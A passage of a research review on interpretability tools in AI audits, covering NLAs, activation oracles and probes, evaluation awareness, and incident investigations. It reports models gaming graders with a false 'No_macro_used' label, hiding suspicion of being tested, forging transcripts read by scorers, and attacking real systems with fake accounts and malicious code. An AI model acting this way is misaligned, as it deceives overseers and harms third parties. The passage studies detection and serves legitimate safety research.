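A predictor agent then read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Agents with a tool could use it up to five times. Depending on the tool, they could question an activation oracle, or choose up to 32 tokens per use and receive either NLA descriptions or the labels of the 15 most active SAE features for each token. The table shows AUROCs for Gemma.

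| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. Results for Qwen3-8B, with Opus as the predictor, were similar. Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement even after varying the number of tool calls and tokens, giving the predictor NLA descriptions of every token in short transcripts, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

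### Naming a cause without calling it one

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 (0.6%). Reading every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

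Weaker hints were common. At least one description seemed to support the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so finding a hint multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only about 1.6. A hint helps even less if someone has already read the transcript, since adding the hints to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by 0.001.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and over 80% of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Opus often seems to have treated the lack of any mention of a causal link as evidence that there was none. NLA descriptions hardly ever state such links, so the omission deserves almost no weight.

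The same inference sometimes leads to the right answer. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a requirement that the chatbot answer in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's text was about whether a model can generate text, so the predictor cut its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25, and the edit made no difference.

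In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would not matter. The probability it gave to a change in behaviour fell from 0.56 without the descriptions to 0.32 with them. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour, so the plausible explanation suggested by the descriptions had made the prediction less accurate.

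Karvonen and colleagues did not let predictors intervene, because an agent that could change the prompt or the activations could run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. They also didn't test linear probes. Their result covers three ways of reading activations, so we don't know whether a probe or an intervention would have helped. Some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit, so it is also unclear how much the predictions could have improved.

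NLAs might still be useful for suggesting causes that an auditor can then test, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use them. For four of that group's case studies, Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of the odd behaviour but no access to activations. The models' first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had suggested in at least 60% of attempts. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the result suggests that once someone has noticed a behaviour, finding possible causes is often easier than choosing between them.

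### Probes and verbalizers on the same task

Other researchers have compared probes and verbalizers on the same activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two open models survey questions with and without an attempt to influence the answer. In one version, a fictional person stated a preference, and in another, which Sood calls social proof, the prompt claimed that most people had chosen a particular option. A trial counted as "swayed" if the influence changed the model's answer to the one suggested.

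Sood took the activation at the end of each influenced prompt, had an NLA describe it, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the words of the description whether the model had been swayed. A linear probe made the same prediction from the activation itself. Sood scored both on questions outside their training data. A third classifier used only the model's answer.

| Evidence | Stated preference (AUROC) | Social proof (AUROC) |
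|---|---|---|
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| The NLA's description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| Linear probe | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The classifier could tell from the descriptions which answer the model gave, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and could often tell which answer the prompt had favoured. But the descriptions added nothing beyond the answer itself for predicting whether the influence had made a difference. The activations contained more information about this, especially for social proof, where a probe using a single dimension reached 0.765.

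As Sood points out, the design favours the probe, which learns to answer exactly this question, while the NLA has to describe the activation in general. The classifier also counts words and word pairs, so it could miss a causal claim that depends on sentence structure. A language model could in principle read the descriptions better, but the language-model judge Sood tested often missed even an obvious sign. Sood planted a distinctive word in every description of a swayed trial and had the judge pick the swayed trial from each pair. It was right only 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other, so this judge can't rule out subtler signs in the descriptions.

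Sood also tested whether the NLA's training would reward a causal statement. Adding a true sentence about whether the user's opinion had swayed the model did not improve the reconstruction more than adding its opposite, and both gave worse reconstructions than adding an unrelated sentence. This is consistent with training never having rewarded the verbalizer for reporting such links. It is weaker evidence about what NLAs could learn, because the reconstructor had probably seen few sentences of this kind. A verbalizer and reconstructor trained from the start on descriptions with causal claims might use them.

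Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compared an activation oracle and an SAE with a much simpler system, an agent called HARP that requires no training. They tested all three methods on versions of Gemma-2-9B. For HARP, they stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. Given an unknown activation, HARP looks up the most similar stored ones and guesses what their texts have in common. It can then build a linear probe for that concept from averages.

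| Task | Activation oracle | HARP | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word in the Taboo models | 80% | 73% | 51% |
| Hidden belief about the user's gender | 91% | 94% | 72% |
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.704 |
| Detecting it among closely related texts (AUROC) | 0.756 | 0.856 | 0.693 |

The oracle's 80% is far above the 21% it scored in its makers' own Taboo test, but here the prompts asked for hints, and related guesses such as "music" for "song" also counted. To find the secret word, HARP searched its database once and reported the main theme of the results. Balasubramanian and Feizi infer that most of the oracle's success on this task comes from a kind of retrieval, though similar scores don't prove that the two methods work alike.

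The last row is more useful for audits, because an auditor usually has to separate a concept from things that resemble it. For this task, HARP built its probe from the difference of means over 25 pairs of sentences that differed only in the concept. When the comparison texts covered related topics, the oracle's score fell by 0.12 and the probe's by only 0.04. The SAE did poorly even though its own feature labels defined the concepts. Its poor result may be due to the labels as much as the features.

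### Experience with activation oracles

Researchers using oracles on less tidy problems report worse results. The experimenters who compared complete and incomplete problems on Qwen3-32B, described earlier, also questioned an oracle about the model's reasoning in mathematics, logic and physics. A judge classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. When they asked the oracle to predict the results of sums before the model gave them, it kept answering "10" and "12", even for sums whose correct answers were 138 and −8,369.

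They also examined about 2,300 points where the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed those that a language model could give from the preceding text, about 5% of all the answers remained. The oracle may have read something from the activations in those cases, but an auditor would have to distinguish them from the other 95%.

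In a test of flattery, the oracle had to recognise when a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.60 on only 20 prompts, which may be no better than chance. A probe reached 0.77, but the experimenters scored it on its own training data. The oracle did better on 15 multiple-choice questions about the reason for a change of direction. It chose the right reason 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the words at that point, a difference of about three answers.

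### Why the two designs disagree

Karvonen and colleagues think implanted traits are unusually easy to read. In a Taboo model, an auditor can look at the token where the assistant's reply begins and pick out any concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The same method works on the model that exploits reward-model biases. It fails for the randomNum error because the cause is two parameter names already in the prompt, among hundreds of other words that had no effect.

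Research on fine-tuned models supports this explanation. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes isolating implanted behaviours by comparing weights before and after fine-tuning and keeping only the strongest direction of change. Behaviour that depends on one strong direction is likely to stand out in the activations too, while a trait learned gradually from varied data may be less concentrated. Karvonen and colleagues also cite work showing that results on model organisms vary significantly with how they were trained, which is one reason to test a tool on many organisms.

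Auditing games and CHIVE also test different things. An auditor in a game doesn't know the hidden trait at the start, so a description that names it can win the game. In CHIVE, the claim already names both the possible cause and the behaviour, so a tool can help only if its output bears on whether one causes the other. NLA descriptions very rarely do. A good result in an auditing game is therefore evidence that a tool can reveal what is present, but weak evidence that it can explain a particular action.

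The activations may not contain the causal link, in which case researchers would have to study the model's weights or the circuits that connect its layers. Or the activations may contain the link, but the tools may fail to report it. Results from Sood's probe for social proof and Denamganaï's probes for hints in a prompt favour the second explanation. If it is right, training verbalizers on the measured effects of edits might improve them. In related work, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved a lot, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so the improvement did not seem to come from special access to their own internal states.

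Other differences could also matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA made for the organism at a layer where they expected to find the secret, while the prediction test used public NLAs for smaller models. The predictors in CHIVE did well without any tool, whereas auditors without training data or an NLA almost always lost the game. Researchers could separate these explanations by using one NLA for both designs on the same models. They could ask an auditor to discover an unknown trait in each organism, then predict which edits would switch it on or off.

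If an auditor suspects that something in the prompt is the cause, they can edit it and sample new responses. CHIVE's investigations did this for about $2 each, excluding the cost of running the target model. Cases with no clean edit are harder, such as judging whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested made a model behave well. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for these cases, because auditors would have to rely on the tools for the same kind of causal judgement, with no experiment to correct any mistakes.

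## How have the kinds of evidence agreed and clashed in audits of released models?

When auditors examine a model before its release, they compare what several methods reveal about the same transcript, because nobody has planted a trait for them to find and editing the prompt can't settle every question. Anthropic has published a number of these comparisons, beginning with its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In most of them, an NLA supplied the first explanation, and the strength of the conclusion depended on what evidence the auditors could check that explanation against.

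### A rigged calculation

During automated testing, auditors noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case in which the user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite an instruction in its system prompt to report results accurately. It might have been relying on its own arithmetic or deliberately misleading the user about what the tool had returned.

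The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and returned to that stored answer. The researchers then checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The model attended to both when it answered, but more strongly to its own earlier result. The agreement is useful because the graph estimates influence between tokens, while the NLA reads one activation at a time.

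The graph doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead, since features for the endings of numbers aren't evidence of intent. The NLA's descriptions did mention deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The timing supports them, but their argument relies on the absence of earlier mentions, and NLAs leave out a great deal. An auditor could test the innocent explanation by giving the model a calculation too hard to do without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should report the tool's result, because it would have no stored answer to return to.

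### Replies in the wrong language

The auditors had better evidence about why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, because they could look outside the model. In the Russian example, the user's mention of vodka does not seem to explain the switch, since the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

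The model also switched into Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Often, it already represented the language before the prompt contained any plausible cue for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty fine-tuning data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, training would have taught the model to detect faint signs of a foreign speaker. They later found training data that fitted this description.

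This is the most convincing of the early cases, since the NLA played no part in creating the faulty data. But only retraining without the faulty examples would show how much of the switching they caused. The discovery also doesn't show whether the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker or just represented Russian as the language of the coming reply, because the faulty data could have taught it either.

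In another case from the same audit, Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a problem although its own calculations kept giving 24, and it seemed increasingly frustrated. The researchers had already suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers before they used the NLA to help trace the behaviour to its training data. Nobody can cue an NLA with a leading question, but a reader with a theory can still find support for it too easily in pages of loosely accurate description. The text about Russian was less open to this problem because it gave the auditors an explanation they had not been looking for.

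### A false label in a script

A more worrying case came from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic described in an April 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model). One training task prohibited macros (stored sequences of commands), but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. It gave no explanation in words. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader that would check the work and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it.

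The script supports this interpretation, since a false statement in a variable's name makes most sense as a message to whoever checks the code. But this also makes the NLA's contribution hard to measure, because a person who saw only the script could guess the same motive, and so could the verbalizer if it recovered the gist of the script from the activation. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of the system card, the verbalizer was an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so it was a very capable reader. Giving the script to a similar model without any activations would show how much the activations added.

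The experiment with odd and even numbers, described earlier, shows that a reward can influence a model that never mentions the reward. Mythos Preview is a different model and its task was more complicated, so the experiment doesn't show why it wrote the false label.

Written reasoning and internal evidence also clashed elsewhere in the audit. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, reports that interpretability tools regularly found representations of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation while the model was doing something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The forbidden action supports the internal evidence over the written reasoning. But a representation of concealment could be active simply because the model was writing code that concealed something. To show that the representation was a motive, auditors would need to find it before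 the action and show that weakening it made the action less likely.

In the same audit, using emotion vectors to steer the model towards pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it towards unpleasant ones made them less common. This confirmed that the vectors affect behaviour, but the effect was the opposite of what someone who had only the labels would probably have predicted. Perhaps unpleasant states such as fear make the model more cautious.

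### From stated to unstated awareness of tests

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe this problem in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising when someone was evaluating it. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

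This is evidence of use, because changing the internal state changed the behaviour. But 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with real customers. The intervention only partly removed the awareness, which would make the figure too low, and pushing on the activations may have disrupted other things, which could make it too high. Pushes of the same size in unrelated directions would help separate these effects. Auditors of Mythos Preview continued this work by searching its activations for unstated awareness and studying what happened when they suppressed it, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

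Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to measure unstated awareness in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. Seven were tests of alignment and nine were tests of capability. They processed each transcript in four steps:

1. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out calls to tools.
2. The NLA described the activation at each token.
3. A grader, itself a language model, judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark and not merely to the format or subject of the task.
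4. The transcript counted as "aware" if the grader flagged even one of the 50 descriptions.

Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader checked whether the model stated awareness in its response.

For comparison, the researchers used internal coding sessions and ordinary traffic from people who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. They also included traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, since these conversations can look like alignment tests. The measure flagged two of the 50 coding sessions, the ones about designing evaluations mentioned earlier. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level.

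The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never stated suspicion. In Anthropic's announcement of the method, the figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions such as deleting important files. It was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

Two flagged sessions in 50 give only a rough estimate of the noise level, since by a standard calculation they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The result for SWE-bench is well above that range, but a score of 6% or 7% on another evaluation could easily be noise. The low rate for ordinary conversations is reassuring about the grader, but it is less informative about coding tests, because ordinary conversations differ from them in many ways besides being real.

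### What the percentages depend on

The rule that one description is enough makes the measure sensitive to the number of tokens. If each description independently has a probability *p* of being flagged, the chance of flagging a transcript with *n* sampled tokens is

P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 50 tokens, a *p* of 0.1% would flag about 5% of transcripts. To flag 26%, *p* would need to be about 0.6%. At that *p*, sampling 10 tokens would flag 6%, and sampling 200 would flag 70%. Real mentions probably cluster in certain transcripts, so the number of tokens sampled would affect the percentage less than this, but it would still affect it.

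Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions. These comparisons also need care when responses differ greatly in length, because 50 tokens cover much more of a short response than of a long one.

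### Changing how test-like a transcript is

Nobody can observe the model's belief, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should change. The first of three such tests compared evaluations with real use.

For the second, they added the steering vectors that the auditors had made from a prompt about testing and a matched control. They added them at every layer, in both directions, at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation at the model's middle layer. On all six evaluations they sampled, steering towards awareness raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it. This was true even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two question-and-answer benchmarks where the model never stated any awareness.

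They also reanalysed transcripts from nine alignment tests in the original audit, where auditors had steered the model away from awareness at strengths up to 0.1. On six, both stated awareness and the NLA measure were already near zero without steering, so neither could fall much. On the other three, both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

This agreement between a geometric direction and a verbal measure may be an artifact of the method, because the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. If the activations there still contained the added vector, the NLA might have described the vector itself, regardless of what the model had concluded about its situation. A cleaner test would be to run the responses written under steering through the model again without steering, and give the resulting activations to the NLA. Any remaining difference would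 come from what the model had written.

For the third test, Claude rewrote the user prompts in 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. The researchers did not change the system prompts because the agentic tasks depended on the instructions and tool descriptions in them. They spot-checked that the rewrites kept the original task, and a separate grader often judged the new versions more realistic. The NLA measure was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations after the rewrite, though several differences were within the noise and some scores were already too low to fall much.

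Together, these results show that the NLA measure tracks something that differs between tests and real use, but they do not rule out the other interpretations that Šekrst and Geld propose.

### The blackmail test

The clearest disagreement came from a test of whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned being tested, but an NLA description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

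Across many transcripts of the same test, however, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA measure detected it, so the measure missed some clear positive cases. This test was the best opportunity to compare the measure with such cases, because it was the only one of the 16 evaluations where stated awareness exceeded 5%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues blame the sampling. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the model might mention a test in only one sentence. If that sentence was 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention a test either.

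The suspicion may have been present at another layer, or the verbalizer may have left it out. The model may also write a sentence about being in a test without representing the idea for long before or after. A probe on the same tokens could show whether the information was there for the NLA to report. Without a check like this, a low NLA score on any of the other evaluations is poor evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

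Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test would be simpler, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that a deceptive model might lie. They hope that an NLA would be more honest because its training rewards a full description of the activation. This is plausible, but the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and might inherit its tendency to leave certain things out. They also acknowledge that linear probes might detect unstated awareness just as well.

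### When a model says it is in a simulation

Investigators later faced the opposite problem, when a model repeatedly said that its real surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases where Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the website where users of the programming language Python get most of their packages.

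In its first report, in July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company later withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its statements alone. By then, Anthropic had several other kinds of evidence about Mythos 5.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
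| Written reasoning | The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but sometimes noted that its next step would work either way |
| Rerunning the model with edited evidence | Clearer signs of a real environment made it acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Showing single tool outputs to fresh copies | The copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system |
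| Follow-up questions | Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them |
| Interpretability | The activations weakly suggested that some statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than it |

The reruns are the strongest evidence in this set. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the main reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The evidence from activations also supported the new conclusion, but Anthropic calls it weak, and it would not have been enough by itself. The comparison with fresh copies is less direct than it looks, because those copies were not given the prompt's claim that there was no internet access and so had less reason to assume a simulation.

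In the transcript of another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, which seemed to show that its earlier mistake had been sincere. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. Interpretability evidence, again weak, suggested that the model had been rationalising what it saw in order to carry on with the task.

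Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the misleading reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Live monitors that block dangerous actions reliably caught the behaviour.

A related dispute followed an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a security exercise. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about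 whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident raises the same question. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models were willing to do so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Lower rates of harm in a simulation don't show whether a model has become more careful or better at recognising simulations. Suppressing the models' awareness of being in a simulation and measuring the rates again, as in the audit of Sonnet 4.5, would test this more directly.

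### Investigations without activations

Investigators don't always have evidence from inside the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and an internal message board. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of interpretability being used.

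The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents expected a scorer to read them and had researched how to alter them. METR found successful small-scale forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better ones that it had missed. Activations might have provided a check that the agents could not edit in the same way, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not either. Henry also notes that existing interpretability tools struggle with long tasks of this kind, a limitation that Nanda and colleagues had described the previous year.

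### Text-based tools in production

By late 2026, Anthropic was using such tools to monitor models as well as to audit them. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and now concentrated on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

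One reason for Anthropic's change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that incidents are becoming more numerous. Investigators often need to know what was happening inside a model when it acted, and the two security investigations had already taken much of the team's time.

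Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is a considerable change from May, when Anthropic said NLAs required too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training. Tools that need less compute would let a monitor read more of each transcript, which would reduce the sampling problem seen in the blackmail test. They would not help at tokens where the verbalizer's output omits a suspicion that the model has just put into words.

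## How should an auditor weigh sources that conflict?

In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, while the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens mentioned no test. Whether these sources conflict depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The model's own sentence is good evidence that it considered the possibility at some point, even though the descriptions omit it. The descriptions do count against the stronger claim that a suspicion of testing shaped the whole response, but only to the extent that the NLA usually reports such suspicions when they exist.

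### What could refute the claim?

Many apparent conflicts arise because two tools test different claims. A probe can detect a state even when intervening on that state changes nothing, since the information may be present but unused. An auditor can avoid this confusion by deciding, before looking at the results, what evidence would count against each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it | Evidence that leaves it open |
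|---|---|---|
| Presence: the activations carry information about being tested | No reader beats a suitable control on new, closely matched transcripts | Changing the state has no effect on behaviour |
| Use: the model's behaviour depends on that information | Changing the state has no effect, although the same kind of change works where use is known | A probe fails, since the model may use information that this probe can't read |
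| Content: the state is about testing | The state responds just as strongly to benchmark formatting when nobody is testing | Steering works, since a state about formatting could have the same effect |

Even the evidence in the middle column is not conclusive. A better reader might find information that all the others missed, for example.

### Three conditions for relying on a description

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions that a verbalizer's description should meet before anyone relies on it. They call them independence, reference and stakes.

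A check is independent if it could prove the description wrong and the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to it. The reconstruction score fails this test because training rewards the verbalizer for raising it. Šekrst and Geld would instead sample claims about what states do, work out what each predicts if someone ablates or steers the state, and give a description credit in proportion to the predictions it gets right. They suggest using the reconstructor to make the steering directions. This takes little compute, but it makes the check less independent, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the two may share a private code. A direction computed as a difference of means, without the NLA, would avoid this problem.

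A sentence refers to a state only if it is about that state, not merely caused by it. A verbalizer's sentence has several causes besides the activation, including its fixed prompt, the summaries from its warm start and the penalty on unusual wording. Šekrst and Geld therefore want reports to put the words that identify a state in one field and claims about what it does in another. A good reconstruction can support an entry in the first field, such as "active on words like 'sorry'", but not one in the second, such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

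Under the stakes condition, the evidence required depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone exploring where to look next may need only separate fields and a known error rate. In an audit, a claim about what a state does should pass an intervention check before the auditor records it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already follow part of this advice. They read descriptions for themes, trust a claim more when it recurs across tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods. Only confirmation by other methods meets the independence condition.

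### When there is nothing to check against

Šekrst and Geld object that outside checks are missing where auditors most need them. They use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. An unreliable tool can suggest a hypothesis as long as someone can then test it. Auditors can test hypotheses about ordinary behaviour by steering the model or inspecting its training data. But nobody can observe whether a released model believes it is being tested, and researchers know a model's hidden objective only if they planted it, as they do in model organisms. Auditors may therefore never be able to justify a hypothesis about a real hidden aim.

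Auditors can refute some claims about what a model represents even when those claims are hard to confirm. Suppose the proposed explanation for a model's poor performance is that it suspects it is being tested. Weakening that suspicion should then raise its score, and the auditor can try this without knowing what the model believes. If the score doesn't change in a well-controlled experiment, the explanation is probably wrong. A rise would be consistent with the explanation, but also with any rival that predicts it, such as the idea that the internal state interpreted as suspicion tracks benchmark formatting.

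### Checking words with a probe

Dingeto tested an outside check that doesn't require changing the model's activations. The test used the version of Pythia-160M described earlier, which had extra training to keep 64 chosen words readable from its activations. An NLA generated claims about which words had appeared recently in the text, and a newly trained probe scored those claims from the activation. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without the extra training. Used as a filter, the probe flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false.

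Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in a description with whichever false word gives the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the score's penalty for the lie. The probe still detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.95 on the specially trained model, because the adversary could edit the description but not the activation. On the ordinary model, the AUROC fell to 0.51, no better than guessing. A probe therefore needs a source that the adversary can't edit and that contains the information in a clearly readable form.

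The experiment is small, with a 160-million-parameter model and mostly single training runs. The benefit also did not extend to words outside the chosen set, where the AUROC was 0.66 with the extra training and 0.70 without it. The claims were about which words had appeared, so the text itself supplied the correct labels. The same check for "the model suspects a test" would require transcripts labelled for suspicion, which auditors lack.

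A probe that isn't confident also provides no support for a description. In a toy setting with an ordinary target model, Dingeto flagged a claim only when a confident probe contradicted it. Every flag was correct, but the method caught only 27 of 733 false claims because the probes were rarely confident.

### What does a second flag add?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model suspected it was being tested in a particular transcript. Two tools each flag 60% of transcripts where the model did suspect a test and 5% of those where it did not.

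Out of 1,000 such transcripts, the claim is true in 100, and the first tool flags 60 of them. It also flags 45 of the other 900. A flag therefore raises the probability from 10% to 60/105, or 57%. How much a flag from the second tool adds depends on how often the second tool flags transcripts that the first has already flagged. If A and B are the two flags,

odds after both = prior odds × P(A | true)/P(A | false) × P(B | A, true)/P(B | A, false).

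If the tools make their errors independently, the last fraction is 0.6/0.05 = 12, and the probability rises to 94%. If both tools are instead responding to the prompt's format, so that the second flags every transcript the first does, the last fraction is 1/1 and the probability stays at 57%.

| Result | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One flag | 57% |
| Two flags, independent errors | 94% |
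| Two flags, where the second tool repeats half of the first tool's false flags | 62% |
| Two flags, both caused by the same prompt format | 57% |
| One tool flags and the other doesn't, independent errors | 36% |

In the third row, the second tool still flags 60% of true cases independently of the first, but sharing half of the false flags removes most of the benefit of a second tool.

An auditor can estimate this overlap by running both tools on transcripts where the claim is known to be false. Two tools that each wrongly flag 5% of 400 such transcripts should both flag about one if their errors are independent, and about ten if they share half their false flags. A few dozen transcripts would be too few to tell these cases apart.

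### Where shared errors come from

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, provide a real case of several tools responding to the same cue. They wanted a model that shows when it recognises a test without saying so in words. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training largely removed mentions of tests and the sign from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

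The sign gives each response a label, and Donnelly and colleagues used these labels to test three kinds of tool: linear probes, an activation oracle, and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens uses an average linear approximation of the later layers to turn an activation into word probabilities. The researchers built all three tools on the original Qwen, so none had information about the sign's meaning, and they used only activations from before the sign appeared.

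The probes, the lens and the oracle all seemed to work on BBH, a benchmark of reasoning problems. At the token just before the model began its reasoning, the readings that did best across four benchmarks had AUROCs on BBH of 0.85 for the probes, 0.78 for the lens and 0.72 for the oracle, and another probe reached 0.93. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. All three tools might have been detecting that word, in which case an auditor would be wrong to count them as independent sources.

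Tools can also share errors for reasons unrelated to the prompt. If an oracle and an NLA both start as copies of the target model, they have the same associations, so both may connect a name with the same country. Denamganaï acknowledges being unable to separate what an NLA reads from the activation from what it takes from this common starting point.

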